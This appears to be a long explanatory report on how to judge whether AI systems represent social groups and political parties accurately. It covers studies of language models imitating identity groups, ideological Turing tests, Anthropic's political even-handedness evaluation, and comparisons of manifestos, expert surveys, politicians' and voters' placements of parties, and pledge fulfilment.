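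One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today. Others asked for views on political issues such as immigration, or whether a message was offensive. People and models replied in their own words. Wang and colleagues converted the replies into numbers representing their meaning or wording, and also placed each on a five-point scale. They then checked whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. Six measures of closeness and four models give 24 comparisons per question. The table shows in how many of these the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

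| Identity given to the model | What life is like | Two political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On the political questions, the models also sounded more like outsiders when they spoke as women (26 of 48) or as Generation Z (27 of 48). When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border, a detail a sighted person might think to add. The effect disappeared on the offensive messages, where the speaker's identity made little difference to the answers.

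Wang and colleagues suggest that the models do worst on groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans, for example, remark on being white less often than other people remark on it. The prompt may also have contributed, since telling a model to speak from a group's perspective invites it to emphasize the identity. When the researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, most of the models' answers moved closer to those of Black participants but did not match them. Names helped less with white identities. The improvement from using names fits both explanations, because a name appears beside what its owner writes and also gives the model less reason to emphasize the identity.

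The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 replies, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. The method may explain some of this, since participants placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. But comparisons of the answers' meaning, which don't use the scale, also found less variety. The models' replies about being non-binary repeatedly mentioned people ignoring their pronouns, while one participant explained that they used both "he" and "they".

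Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 produced as many unusual word combinations as people did, but only because it had begun to write nonsense. Its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did. On three of the four models, invented characters described in at least five sentences each produced a wider range of replies than demographic labels did. A wide range is useful for finding opinions a designer hadn't thought of, but it doesn't show how many members hold each one.

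Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same faults as long as developers train them to predict likely online text. They make no claim about other kinds of training, such as training on text labelled with its author's identity. Models have changed a great deal since mid-2023, so someone would need to repeat the experiment to know how today's compare. The human answers used for comparison have limits too, because blind people who do paid online surveys may not be typical of blind people in general.

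None of the 16 identities was a political party. The argument probably partly applies to parties, since opponents write much of what appears online about a party's voters. But party supporters announce their allegiance more readily than most people announce their race.

The best argument for letting members decide may be a moral one. Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders have a long record of speaking for disabled people and getting their wishes wrong. For instance, relatives and carers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment when many autistic people wanted inclusion and less stigma. On this view, an answer about what life is like for a group is valid because it comes from a member, so an AI's answer can resemble a member's but can't replace it.

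### Whether members recognise the account

A survey restricts members to questions and options that somebody else wrote. Under the recognition standard, the AI describes the group's view and the reasons for it, and the description is correct if members accept it as theirs. This standard suits the task of arguing in a group's voice.

The economist Bryan Caplan named the best-known version the ideological Turing test in a post on the economics website Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman had suggested that liberals could explain what conservatives think but conservatives couldn't do the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed to check this by joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question the group for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. A participant passes by stating opposing views "as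 clearly and persuasively as their proponents". Caplan wanted to compare people from the same field, since a novelist's failure to explain Keynesian economics would be little evidence about the novelist's side.

If an AI took Caplan's place and imitated a liberal perfectly, the judges would have to guess, and about one in six should pick it as the impostor. With 30 judges that is five votes, but it could easily get nine by chance. Telling a perfect imitation from a fairly good one would take hundreds of judges. They would need to be spread across several chat rooms, because judges who watch the same conversation tend to make the same mistakes.

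Passing as a member is different from passing as a human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports an experiment in which a judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to tell which was which. The paper calls this a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person unnoticed. A machine that passes this test could still give reasons for closing nuclear power stations that no Green would give. Members could also recognise an AI by its tidy paragraphs and reject it even though it described their views perfectly. A tester can guard against this by having one editor put every answer into the same style before the members see it.

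In 2012, Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt reported a well-known experiment on how well people understand the other side, using survey answers as the standard of accuracy. In it, 2,212 Americans filled in a questionnaire about moral values, either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants got the direction of the differences between the two groups right but exaggerated their size, and liberals were the least accurate. This counts against Krugman's suggestion, although the test covered general moral concerns and not economic arguments. People also exaggerated how extreme their own side was. That is more troubling for the recognition standard, because a conservative who believes that conservatives are more extreme than they are may accept a caricature as accurate.

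Recognition can also be tested without a disguise. A reader's comment on Econlib describes debates at the Long Now Foundation in which each speaker had to restate the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction. In a similar effort with AI, reported in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to write statements of what a small discussion group agreed on. Group members preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The researchers had formed the groups from strangers, so there was no established creed for the model to misdescribe.

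### Anthropic's standard for Claude

Anthropic has made recognition an explicit aim for its Claude models. The behaviours listed in its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) include passing the ideological Turing test by "describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave and, according to Anthropic, directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The corresponding passage, on political topics, asks Claude to "provide the best case for most viewpoints if asked to do so" but leaves out the clause about recognition. The strongest case for a view may differ from the one its holders would make. For example, many listeners might find the working hours of shop staff a better argument against Sunday shopping than the sabbath, even though it isn't the religious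 party's own argument.

The same passage says Claude should be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". This makes the audience's judgement part of the standard again, though "rightly" implies that approval alone isn't enough.

Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of political even-handedness compared a model's replies to opposing requests, but didn't ask Democrats or Republicans whether they recognized their views in those replies. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for help from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had given both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Llama 4 66%. Two equally shallow caricatures could score well because the grader compared the replies with each other.

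AI graders are quick and consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. But a recognition test needs to record when a Democrat and a Republican disagree about whether a reply is fair, and a more consistent grader would hide that disagreement. Graders can also all miss the same problem, or one can miss a problem that others catch. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

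### Flattering accounts and the choice of judges

Members may accept an account because it makes them look good. Suppose an AI says that a residents' group opposes a wind farm out of concern for rare birds, but an anonymous survey finds that most members worry about the value of their houses. The members might well endorse the AI's explanation. They needn't be lying, since some of them do care about birds, but the AI has still got the main reason wrong.

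A tester can find out how much flattery affects members' judgments by adding decoys. Members would see several accounts in random order, including an accurate one, one written to flatter them, and one with a false statement about the group's policy. If they accept the flattering account more often than the accurate one, their acceptance is poor evidence of accuracy. Members who miss the false statement don't know the policy well enough to grade an AI on it.

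Choosing the judges matters as much as choosing whom to survey. A reader commenting on Caplan's post suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would find it easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives. Judges therefore have to be members of the group. They also have to be a fair sample of it, because volunteers are likely to be activists, who may reject an account that most ordinary members would accept.

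No account will satisfy everyone in a divided group, so requiring every judge to accept it makes little sense. A better standard is how often the same judges accept accounts written by real members. If they accept 70% of those and 65% of the AI's, the AI is close to the best anyone could expect. With 200 separate verdicts on each kind of account, the margin of error on that five-point gap is about nine points, so the AI might be as good as the members. In a party split 55–45, the tester could also ask the AI to present each camp's case and have each camp judge the version of its own.

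## How far the sources agree with one another

Researchers can check manifestos, experts, official answers and surveys against one another, since they can't look up a party's true position. Political scientists call this cross-validation, or triangulation. If coders who read a party's manifesto, experts who follow its behaviour and the party's own politicians all put it in roughly the same place, it probably stands there.

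Comparing sources can work even if all of them are flawed. Marks (2007) argues in *Introduction: Triangulation and the Square Root Law* that comparing observations with different biases improves accuracy. In *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge*, Ecker, Jenny and colleagues (2022) explain that this assumes every source contains error but the systematic errors of different sources don't overlap much. If they do overlap, sources can agree because they share the same error.

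Suppose two sources, such as experts and voters, score the same parties, and each source's scores have a variance of 100. Real differences between the parties account for 60 of this, and error accounts for the other 40. If the errors are independent, the scores correlate at 60/100 = 0.60. If half of the error variance is instead common to both sources, perhaps because the experts and voters read the same newspapers, the correlation rises to (60 + 20)/100 = 0.80, although neither source is more accurate.

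When several sources share an error, the most accurate source can also look like the least accurate. If a party belongs at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, but experts and voters both put it at 5 because of its old reputation, a manifesto score of 3 will look like the outlier.

### Four sources on European integration

In *Crossvalidating data on party positioning on European integration*, Marks, Hooghe and colleagues (2007) looked directly for shared error by comparing four sources from the 1990s on 65 parties: an expert survey, national manifestos, a survey of voters, and a survey of members of national parliaments and the European Parliament. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the politicians' answers, 0.78 with the manifestos and 0.75 with the voters' placements.

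Marks and colleagues then extracted the pattern common to all four sources. The experts' ratings matched it almost perfectly, at 0.99, so the researchers concluded that the expert survey was the most valid source. That conclusion depends on their stated assumption that the common pattern is closer to the truth than any single source.

Marks and colleagues predicted each source from the other three and counted the difference as error. The experts' and manifestos' errors correlated at 0.38, and both were largest for parties on the far left and far right. This correlation compares the size of the errors, not their direction, so it shows that the same parties are hard to place from either source, but not that both sources put them in the same wrong place. The method cannot detect a bias common to all four sources, because the sources would still agree with one another.

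Disagreement between sources can be more informative than agreement, because it can show researchers where to look for errors. The manifesto data contained no negative statement about European integration from the Vlaams Blok, a Flemish radical-right party, but eight of nine experts rated the party as opposed. Marks and colleagues read its 1995 manifesto, which rejected the Maastricht Treaty, and counted 1,037 words critical of integration and 604 in favour. The coders had recorded no such negative statement for any of the ten Belgian parties in the data, so the mistake was clearly in the coding.

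The 1998 manifesto of the PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party, had far more positive than negative statements about Europe, but experts rated the party as sceptical. Moderates had drafted the manifesto while the party was deeply split. Both sources may have been accurate, since the count of statements measured the document and the experts were rating the party.

### Politicians, experts and manifestos

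Ecker and colleagues used a larger set of politicians' answers, which covered the left-right scale as well as Europe. The IntUne survey questioned about 1,400 members of national parliaments in early 2007 and about 1,100 in late 2009. The members placed themselves on an 11-point left-right scale and gave their attitude to European integration. Ecker and colleagues averaged the answers for each party. The members were describing their own views, so the average is not an official party position.

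They compared these averages with Chapel Hill ratings from 2006 and 2010, which came from very similar questions, and with manifestos scored on the logit scale. They used national manifestos for left and right, and Euromanifestos, the programmes that parties publish for European Parliament elections, for European integration. The combined data cover 131 parties in 17 EU countries, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100. They used the politicians' answers as an outside benchmark, without assuming that the answers were correct.

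An ordinary correlation would be too generous a test. If one source put every party 20 points further right than another, the two would still correlate perfectly. Ecker and colleagues therefore used the concordance coefficient, which multiplies two numbers:

concordance = precision × accuracy.

Precision is the ordinary correlation, and measures how closely the parties follow a straight line when one source is plotted against the other. Accuracy measures how close that line is to the one on which both sources give identical scores:

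accuracy = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²).

Here v is the ratio of the two sources' standard deviations, and u is the difference between their averages divided by the square root of the product of their standard deviations. When the sources have the same average and the same standard deviation, v is 1, u is 0 and accuracy is 1.

Suppose both sources in the example of the 20-point difference have a standard deviation of 20. Then v and u are both 1 and accuracy is 2/3, so the concordance is 0.67 despite the perfect correlation. If instead the sources had the same average but every party's distance from it was half as large in one source as in the other, v would be 2, u would be 0 and the concordance would be 0.80.

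| Compared with politicians | Precision | Accuracy | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, left-right | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Manifestos, left-right | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Experts, European integration | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Euromanifestos, European integration | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

Each concordance is the product of the two numbers before it, apart from rounding. On the left-right scale, politicians and experts agree closely, and the remaining differences are almost entirely random. Manifestos show more random scatter and larger systematic differences. The scatter alone would lower their concordance to 0.63, and the systematic differences lower it further to 0.36.

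Part of the disagreement is systematic. The manifesto scores agreed well with the politicians' answers for moderate parties, but were consistently more moderate than those answers for parties at either end. The clustering of Rile scores in the middle can't explain this, because Ecker and colleagues didn't use Rile. Coding errors may be one reason, since misreading a far-left manifesto can hardly make it look further left. Parties may also sound more moderate in print than they are.

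The conversion to a common scale may also have contributed. Logit scores have no endpoints, so Ecker and colleagues set 0 and 100 at the most extreme manifestos in their data. A few unusual manifestos could therefore push the rest close together on the scale. But their main findings held when they used another formula with fixed endpoints.

The gap between sources was larger for some parties than for others. When a party had no manifesto available, the project estimated its score, and these estimates were about 12 points further from the politicians' answers than scores taken from a party's own programme. For expert ratings, the number of experts made no measurable difference, but the gap was about eight points smaller when a party's experts agreed completely than when they disagreed completely. A tester deciding whether to trust an expert rating would therefore learn more from how closely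 the experts agree than from how many there are.

The figure of 0.87 does not rule out shared error, because both sources could make extreme parties look too moderate. Experts tend to place these parties too close to the middle, and Ecker and colleagues note that the parties' more moderate members may be more willing to answer surveys.

On European integration, neither experts nor manifestos were clearly closer to the politicians' own answers. The sources diverged most over parties that support integration. Experts and Euromanifestos often indicated very strong support where the politicians' answers were only moderately favourable. Marks and colleagues, by contrast, found experts the best source on Europe. Ecker and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the earlier study used national manifestos and a different scaling formula.

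### Voting advice data

Neither study included the positions in voting advice applications. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues compared the positions in one such application, euandi, with Chapel Hill ratings and Manifesto Project data around the European elections of 2009, 2014 and 2019. They grouped the euandi statements into three dimensions: economic left-right, European integration, and a cultural dimension from liberal to conservative. The table shows the correlations for all three elections together.

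| Dimension | euandi and experts | euandi and manifestos | Experts and manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic left-right | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Cultural | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| European integration | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also report concordance coefficients, which are almost the same as the correlations because they first standardised each source to the same average and spread. This makes the coefficient's accuracy component close to 1, however much the original scores differed.

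Manifestos again agree least with the other sources, especially on economic policy. But some of the disagreement arose because the researchers used only the 15 statements that euandi had included at all three elections. Just two of these were about the economy, and those two couldn't separate left socialist parties from social democrats, which the Chapel Hill experts placed well apart. When the researchers used every available statement, the correlations with experts rose to about 0.85 on the cultural and European dimensions. The correlations on the economic dimension changed less, ranging from 0.70 to 0.81 depending on the election.

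The close match between euandi and Chapel Hill is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on experts. Country experts checked or decided the euandi positions. However, parties that supplied their own answers were closer to their Chapel Hill ratings than parties placed by experts alone, which suggests that shared opinions among experts don't explain the whole match. The difference was modest, and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used all the statements.

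Sources can also agree because they share a method. On economic policy, Euromanifestos correlated at 0.73 with national manifestos in 2009 and 0.79 in 2014, but at only 0.36 and 0.38 with the experts. Coders classify both kinds of manifesto in much the same way, so some of their agreement may come from the coding. On European integration, Euromanifestos instead correlated more closely with the experts (about 0.78) than with national manifestos (0.54), probably because a programme for a European election contains more about Europe.

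### Where voters think parties stand

Many election surveys also ask voters to place each party on a scale, usually from 0 to 10, and researchers use the average as the party's position. Unlike a survey of a party's supporters, these questions ask respondents to describe the party, not themselves. A large sample makes the average precise, but it still measures voters' impressions of the party.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that party loyalties and media coverage can distort those impressions, and that voters may know little about small parties. Gatti (2026), in *Measuring Issue Congruence in Western Europe*, describes a tendency to place one's own party nearer the centre and disliked parties nearer the extremes.

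It is also unclear what voters mean by left and right. According to *How Voters Form Left-Right Images of Parties*, many researchers assume that voters use the terms to summarise policy differences. Many others doubt this, because most voters can't or don't connect policy debates to the left-right scale coherently. Voters may also judge a party's position by its coalition partners. *Governing Coalition Partners' Images Shift in Parallel but Do Not Converge* reports survey evidence from 21 European party systems that voters see coalition partners moving in the same direction over time. A party could therefore seem to have moved because its partner did.

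Voters' placements of parties often match experts' ratings. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues found that the two correlated at 0.74 on left and right and 0.70 on European integration. Voters' left-right placements correlated at 0.65 with those from euandi but at only 0.39 with those from manifestos. Voters and experts could agree closely because both know the parties well or because both rely on the same reputations.

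### Agreement on position but not on movement

When a party changes its policy, its reputation may lag behind, so agreement on how parties have moved is a harder test of the sources than agreement on where parties stand. In *A Problem with Empirical Studies of Party Policy Shifts*, Adams, Bernardi and colleagues (2019) compared party positions based on manifestos, experts and voters. They used two successive national elections in each of 11 European countries for left-right positions, and the 2009 and 2014 European elections in 16 countries for positions on European integration. They first correlated the sources' measures of party positions at one date, then their measures of the change between the two dates.

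| Pair of sources | Left-right position | Left-right shift | Position on Europe | Shift on Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos and experts | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Manifestos and voters | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Experts and voters | 0.95 | −0.18 | 0.84 | −0.13 |

The sources agree well on where parties stand but hardly at all on how their positions have shifted. None of the correlations between the sources' measures of these shifts is statistically significant. Small samples could partly explain this (46 parties for left-right and 68 for Europe), so Adams and colleagues repeated the analysis with all comparable data since 1999. The highest correlation was then 0.18 across 94 left-right shifts and 0.08 across 184 shifts on Europe.

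Their explanation is statistical. Parties differ a great deal from one another, but a single party seldom moves far between elections, so the same amount of error does much more damage to a measurement of movement. Reliability can be written as a share of variance:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

Suppose parties' true positions on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 20, and a source's errors have a standard deviation of 8. The reliability of the measured positions is 20² / (20² + 8²) = 400/464, or 0.86. Now suppose the true shifts between two elections have a standard deviation of only 4. A measured shift contains the errors from both dates, so its reliability is 4² / (4² + 8² + 8²) = 16/144, or 0.11. Two such sources with independent errors would correlate at 0.86 on positions and 0.11 on shifts, which is not far from what Adams and colleagues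 found.

The calculation assumes that a source's errors at the two dates are unrelated. If a source always puts a party 10 points too far left, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the shift is correct even though both positions are wrong.

McDonald and colleagues claim that manifesto scores show movement that expert surveys miss. In the left-right data, the average shift in manifesto scores was 9.2 points, nearly half the standard deviation between parties (19.4). The average shift in expert ratings was 0.26 points, about a ninth of the standard deviation between parties (2.28). Manifesto scores do move more, but neither experts nor voters confirm the movement. It could still be real, because expert ratings may change too little to confirm it. Adams and colleagues also had to estimate expert ratings for years between surveys, which would smooth out sudden changes.

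To deal with the problem, they suggest repeating an analysis with several sources, measuring change over a longer period, or choosing the source that suits the question, such as voters' perceptions for a study of how voters react. In the invented example, a longer period in which true shifts had a standard deviation of 12 would raise the reliability to 144/272, or 0.53, but longer periods leave fewer shifts to study. The choice of source can change the result. In *Why parties gain votes when the public perceives them shifting to the right*, Adams et al. (2023) found that shifts voters perceived had strong effects on elections, while shifts in manifestos had no detectable effect.

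Adams and colleagues warn that comparisons between like-minded parties may have the same problem. If the true positions of a group of centrist parties have a standard deviation of 6 and the errors still have one of 8, reliability falls to 36/100, or 0.36. High agreement across all parties is therefore weak evidence that a source can tell two neighbouring parties apart. An AI test on which of two Christian democratic parties is further right, or on whether one has moved since the last election, needs better evidence than a correlation of 0.9 across the whole spectrum.

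### Agreement on single issues

Voters are more likely to ask about immigration or the environment than about a party's place on a broad scale. Gatti compared the sources on five such issues, using the gap between a party's position and the views of its voters. If a party stands at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and its voters average 0.5, the gap is 0.2, so the party is to the right of its voters.

Gatti calculated three sets of these gaps for 60 parties and their voters in 12 Western European countries in 2014. The first set came from Chapel Hill party positions and an election survey of voters, the second from Euromanifestos and the same survey, and the third entirely from euandi, where parties and users respond to identical statements. The table shows how the three sets correlated.

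| Issue | Manifestos and experts | Manifestos and euandi | Experts and euandi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Immigration | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| European integration | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Gender issues | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Environment | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Agreement is much weaker than in the studies of broad dimensions, except on European integration. The correlations are imprecise with 60 pairs. For example, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.47. But on redistribution, the upper end of the interval for manifestos and experts is only about 0.15.

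Some of the weakness comes from comparing gaps between parties and their voters instead of party positions. A gap, like a shift, contains the errors of two measurements, and it is often small because parties tend to attract voters who agree with them. Gatti has no left-right result for the same pairs, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to the issues themselves. For manifestos and experts, the true correlation between party positions may be even lower than the figure in the table, because both sets of gaps use the same voter survey and any error in it would raise their correlation.

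Gatti attributes the manifestos' poor results mainly to a scoring method that depends on how much a party writes about each subject. The problem may be more in how the manifestos are coded than in the documents themselves, as Ruedin found for immigration.

The disagreement might also have come from euandi's users, who are not typical voters. Gatti weighted the users by age, gender and education to match each party's voters, and the correlations barely changed. The gaps calculated from euandi and from manifestos differed less when the manifesto was long, and more when the party was new to euandi. The gaps calculated from euandi and from expert ratings differed more when the experts disagreed with one another, as Ecker and colleagues had found on the left-right scale.

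Of the main figures below, those from Ecker and colleagues are concordance coefficients and the rest are correlations. Consistent differences between sources lower a concordance coefficient but not a correlation, so the correlations tend to be higher.

| Pair of sources | Dimension or issue | Agreement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians and experts | Left-right | 0.87 | Ecker and colleagues |
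| Politicians and manifestos | Left-right | 0.36 | Ecker and colleagues |
| Politicians and experts | European integration | 0.60 | Ecker and colleagues |
| Politicians and manifestos | European integration | 0.56 | Ecker and colleagues |
| euandi and experts | Economic left-right | 0.75 | Ferreira da Silva and colleagues |
| euandi and manifestos | Economic left-right | 0.47 | Ferreira da Silva and colleagues |
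| Manifestos and experts | Left-right position | 0.78 | Adams and colleagues |
| Manifestos and experts | Left-right shift | 0.25 | Adams and colleagues |
| Experts and voters | Left-right position | 0.95 | Adams and colleagues |
| Experts and voters | Left-right shift | −0.18 | Adams and colleagues |
| euandi and experts | Party–voter gap, five issues | 0.27 to 0.72 | Gatti |
| euandi and manifestos | Party–voter gap, five issues | −0.09 to 0.63 | Gatti |

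## Whether parties publish what they intend

Party positions taken from manifestos agree less closely with those given by experts and politicians than the experts and politicians agree with each other, and coding error explains only part of the gap. Another possible reason is that parties don't publish everything they intend to do. A party that wants to run every school from the capital might leave this out of its programme because voters in the provinces would object. An AI that repeated the programme accurately would then mislead voters about the party.

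Defenders of manifestos reply that publishing a promise limits what a party can do afterwards. Opponents quote it, the faction that fought for it complains if ministers drop it, and possible coalition partners use it as a starting point in negotiations. If promises bind parties, the manifesto is the party's position, whatever its leaders think in private.

### Positions missing from manifestos

The best evidence that manifestos leave out unpopular positions comes from a study by Benoit and colleagues that tested language models' readings of manifestos against expert ratings (*American Journal of Political Science*, version dated July 2025). The study used 235 manifestos in 21 languages, from elections between 1989 and 2019. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each summarised a manifesto's content on six issues, in 300 to 400 words per issue. Each model then scored all three summaries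 of an issue from 1 to 7, once with sample scores to guide it and once without. The researchers averaged the scores, up to 18 per manifesto and issue, and compared the averages with expert surveys.

| Issue | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Social and lifestyle issues | 0.92 |
| European Union | 0.91 |
| Immigration | 0.89 |
| Taxes and public spending | 0.87 |
| Environment | 0.82 |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 |

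A run about three months earlier had given 0.76 for the environment and 0.40 for decentralisation (moving power from national government to regions and localities). Experts placed parties everywhere from strongly in favour of decentralisation to strongly opposed, but nearly every manifesto supported some form of it. If the texts barely differ, even a perfect reader can't reproduce the experts' ranking from them.

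Random error is part of the explanation too. The models' average scores on decentralisation correlated at only 0.69 between the two runs, and the scores from two halves of an expert panel typically correlate at 0.78. Two measures of the same thing with that much error would correlate at about √(0.69 × 0.78), or 0.73. The experts' and models' scores correlated at 0.49, so the two were probably measuring partly different things.

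The pattern is similar but milder on the environment, where few manifestos oppose environmental protection. On immigration and the European Union, by contrast, the models' scores were spread across the scale much as the experts' were. Few voters want more pollution, but many want less immigration, so a party can gain by demanding it in its manifesto.

Benoit and colleagues think that parties play down their opposition to decentralisation and environmental protection for strategic reasons, and that experts in effect correct for this. Alternatively, experts may be rating parties on their reputations as well as on what they have published. A party whose founders wanted to abolish regional parliaments might keep a centralist rating long after it had changed its mind. The study can't show which explanation is right. Benoit and colleagues define a party's true position as the one that motivates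 its leaders' actions, and they accept that nobody can observe it.

On the environment, some of the gap may come from the survey question. The Chapel Hill survey asks experts whether a party would put environmental protection or economic growth first when the two conflict. A party can promise both cleaner air and faster growth in its manifesto without saying which it would give up. The experts then have to infer its priority, so a gap can appear even if the party has concealed nothing and the experts have made no mistake.

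The models might also have relied on the parties' reputations. To check, Benoit and colleagues removed party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99, which suggests that the names had little effect on the scoring. But the models had written those summaries from full manifestos that included the names, so reputation could still have influenced the summaries.

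When a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer a position from the party's general ideology, while Claude and Gemini more often reported no position. GPT-4o's inferences don't seem to have improved its agreement with experts. On decentralisation, scores based on its summaries correlated with expert ratings at between 0.21 and 0.29, compared with 0.41 to 0.50 for Claude's. Claude's summaries left more manifestos without a score, though, so the ones that were scored may have been easier.

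A party can also print an unpopular position but give it little space. *Manifestos and the "two faces" of parties* (Harmel, Tan and colleagues, 2018) points out that a single manifesto has to satisfy both members and voters, and suggests that its writers can keep the position members want and adjust the emphasis to suit voters. In Labour's 1970 manifesto, only 0.4% of the statements favoured nationalisation, yet coders who judged the content of those statements scored the party at −4 on a scale where −5 was furthest left.

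Harmel and colleagues also compared the two methods on centralisation, using 69 manifestos from Britain, West Germany and the United States. Coders' judgments of a party's position were essentially unrelated to its balance of statements for and against centralisation (a correlation of −0.11). This weakens one part of the case that parties conceal what they intend. Benoit and colleagues cite the Manifesto Project's very low counts of statements against decentralisation, but a few lines can commit a party to a position. The models' summaries are better evidence than these counts because they cover what a manifesto proposes, even if it does so briefly.

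### Greener in print

Corti and Siraj (2026) found a similar gap in 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every sentence on two subjects, environmental protection and climate change, from 0 (opposed) to 5 (central to the programme). The researchers averaged the scores of the sentences that dealt with each subject and compared the results with Chapel Hill ratings, converted to the same range, for 25 parties in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

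| | Environmental protection | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with experts | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Average gap, models greener than experts | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Gap for the model closest to experts | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gap for the model furthest from experts | 0.87 | 1.12 |

The models ranked the parties much as the experts did but scored them greener. The average gap was about a point and a half on Chapel Hill's 0-to-10 scale. If tested against the experts' scores, an AI that had learned parties' positions from their manifestos would do well on ranking but worse on exact placement.

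Corti and Siraj attribute the gap mainly to the difference between what parties promise and what experts judge them to do. They didn't test this explanation separately, and they acknowledge that their method may have contributed to the gap. All three models read the same sentences, yet the gap on climate change was more than twice as large for one model as for another. Since every model scored the parties greener on average, the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

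Averaging only the relevant sentences could also make a party look greener than it is. A manifesto with two favorable sentences about forests and nothing else on the environment might score 4 out of 5, whereas experts would probably take the neglect into account. The scales also differ, because the midpoint of the experts' scale is a balance between the environment and growth, while the models' scale has no neutral midpoint, so a 2.5 suggests moderate support.

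The models received each batch of sentences with the party's name and its group in the European Parliament, and with an instruction to ignore both. If they used this information anyway, their scores probably moved closer to the experts' because they partly reflected the party's reputation. The gap between the texts and the experts could therefore be larger than measured, and the agreement on ranking weaker.

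The scores of two radical-right parties suggest that the gap varies between parties. The models gave Spain's Vox 0.20 on environmental protection and Germany's AfD 0.29 on climate change. Expert ratings can't go below 0, so these scores are at most 0.20 and 0.29 points greener than the experts' ratings. Both parties stated their opposition plainly, presumably because it appeals to their voters.

Neither party had ever been in national government, so their gaps may also be small because they had never had the chance to break promises in office. Comparing governing parties with mainstream parties that had stayed in opposition would be more informative. If the gap were just as large for the opposition parties, broken promises in office couldn't be the cause.

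### Strategy and moderation

Ecker and colleagues offer a more general explanation for why manifestos differ from other sources. Parties write manifestos to present an image that will win votes. Politicians who answer an anonymous survey outside a campaign have less reason to adjust their answers, and independent experts should have none. On the left-right scale, manifestos make parties look most centrist, expert ratings make them look most extreme, and politicians' survey answers fall in between.

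The politicians closely matched the experts on left and right, which is some of the best evidence against expert error. Experts relying on a party's outdated reputation would probably not have agreed so well with its own members of parliament. However, a party's leaders may have intended something other than what its politicians personally wanted.

Ecker and colleagues didn't measure how strategic any source was, so the order of the sources is only suggestive. Coding error would also make manifestos look more centrist. Strategy can't explain why the experts' ratings, like the manifestos, made many parties look more supportive of European integration than their politicians were.

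Strategic manifestos may be more likely to look popular than centrist. On decentralisation, they cluster in favour, well away from the middle of the scale. On the left-right scale, the popular position may be close to the centre.

### How often parties keep their promises

Research on election pledges is the strongest evidence against the view that manifestos are just advertising. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries with what governments then did. They counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could test whether it was fulfilled, so they included promises to cut a particular tax but not promises to respect families.

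Parties that entered government kept a clear majority of their pledges at least in part. An earlier version of the study, by Thomson and colleagues, covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns and gives these figures:

| Parties in government | Pledges | At least partly kept |
|---|---|---|
| All governing parties | 8,547 | 59% |
| British single-party majority governments | 575 | 86% |
| Swedish single-party minority governments | 129 | 87% |
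| Swedish majority coalition | 135 | 68% |

Some promises were easy to keep, such as the 755 of governing parties' 8,547 pledges that were to leave things as they were. Governments kept 89% of those, and without them the overall figure falls from 59% to 56%. Even parties that didn't enter government often got what they had promised. In Germany, 45% of the opposition's pledges were at least partly fulfilled. Governing parties sometimes make the same pledges as their opponents, and some policies would go ahead under any government, so a fulfilled pledge doesn't always show that the promise made a difference.

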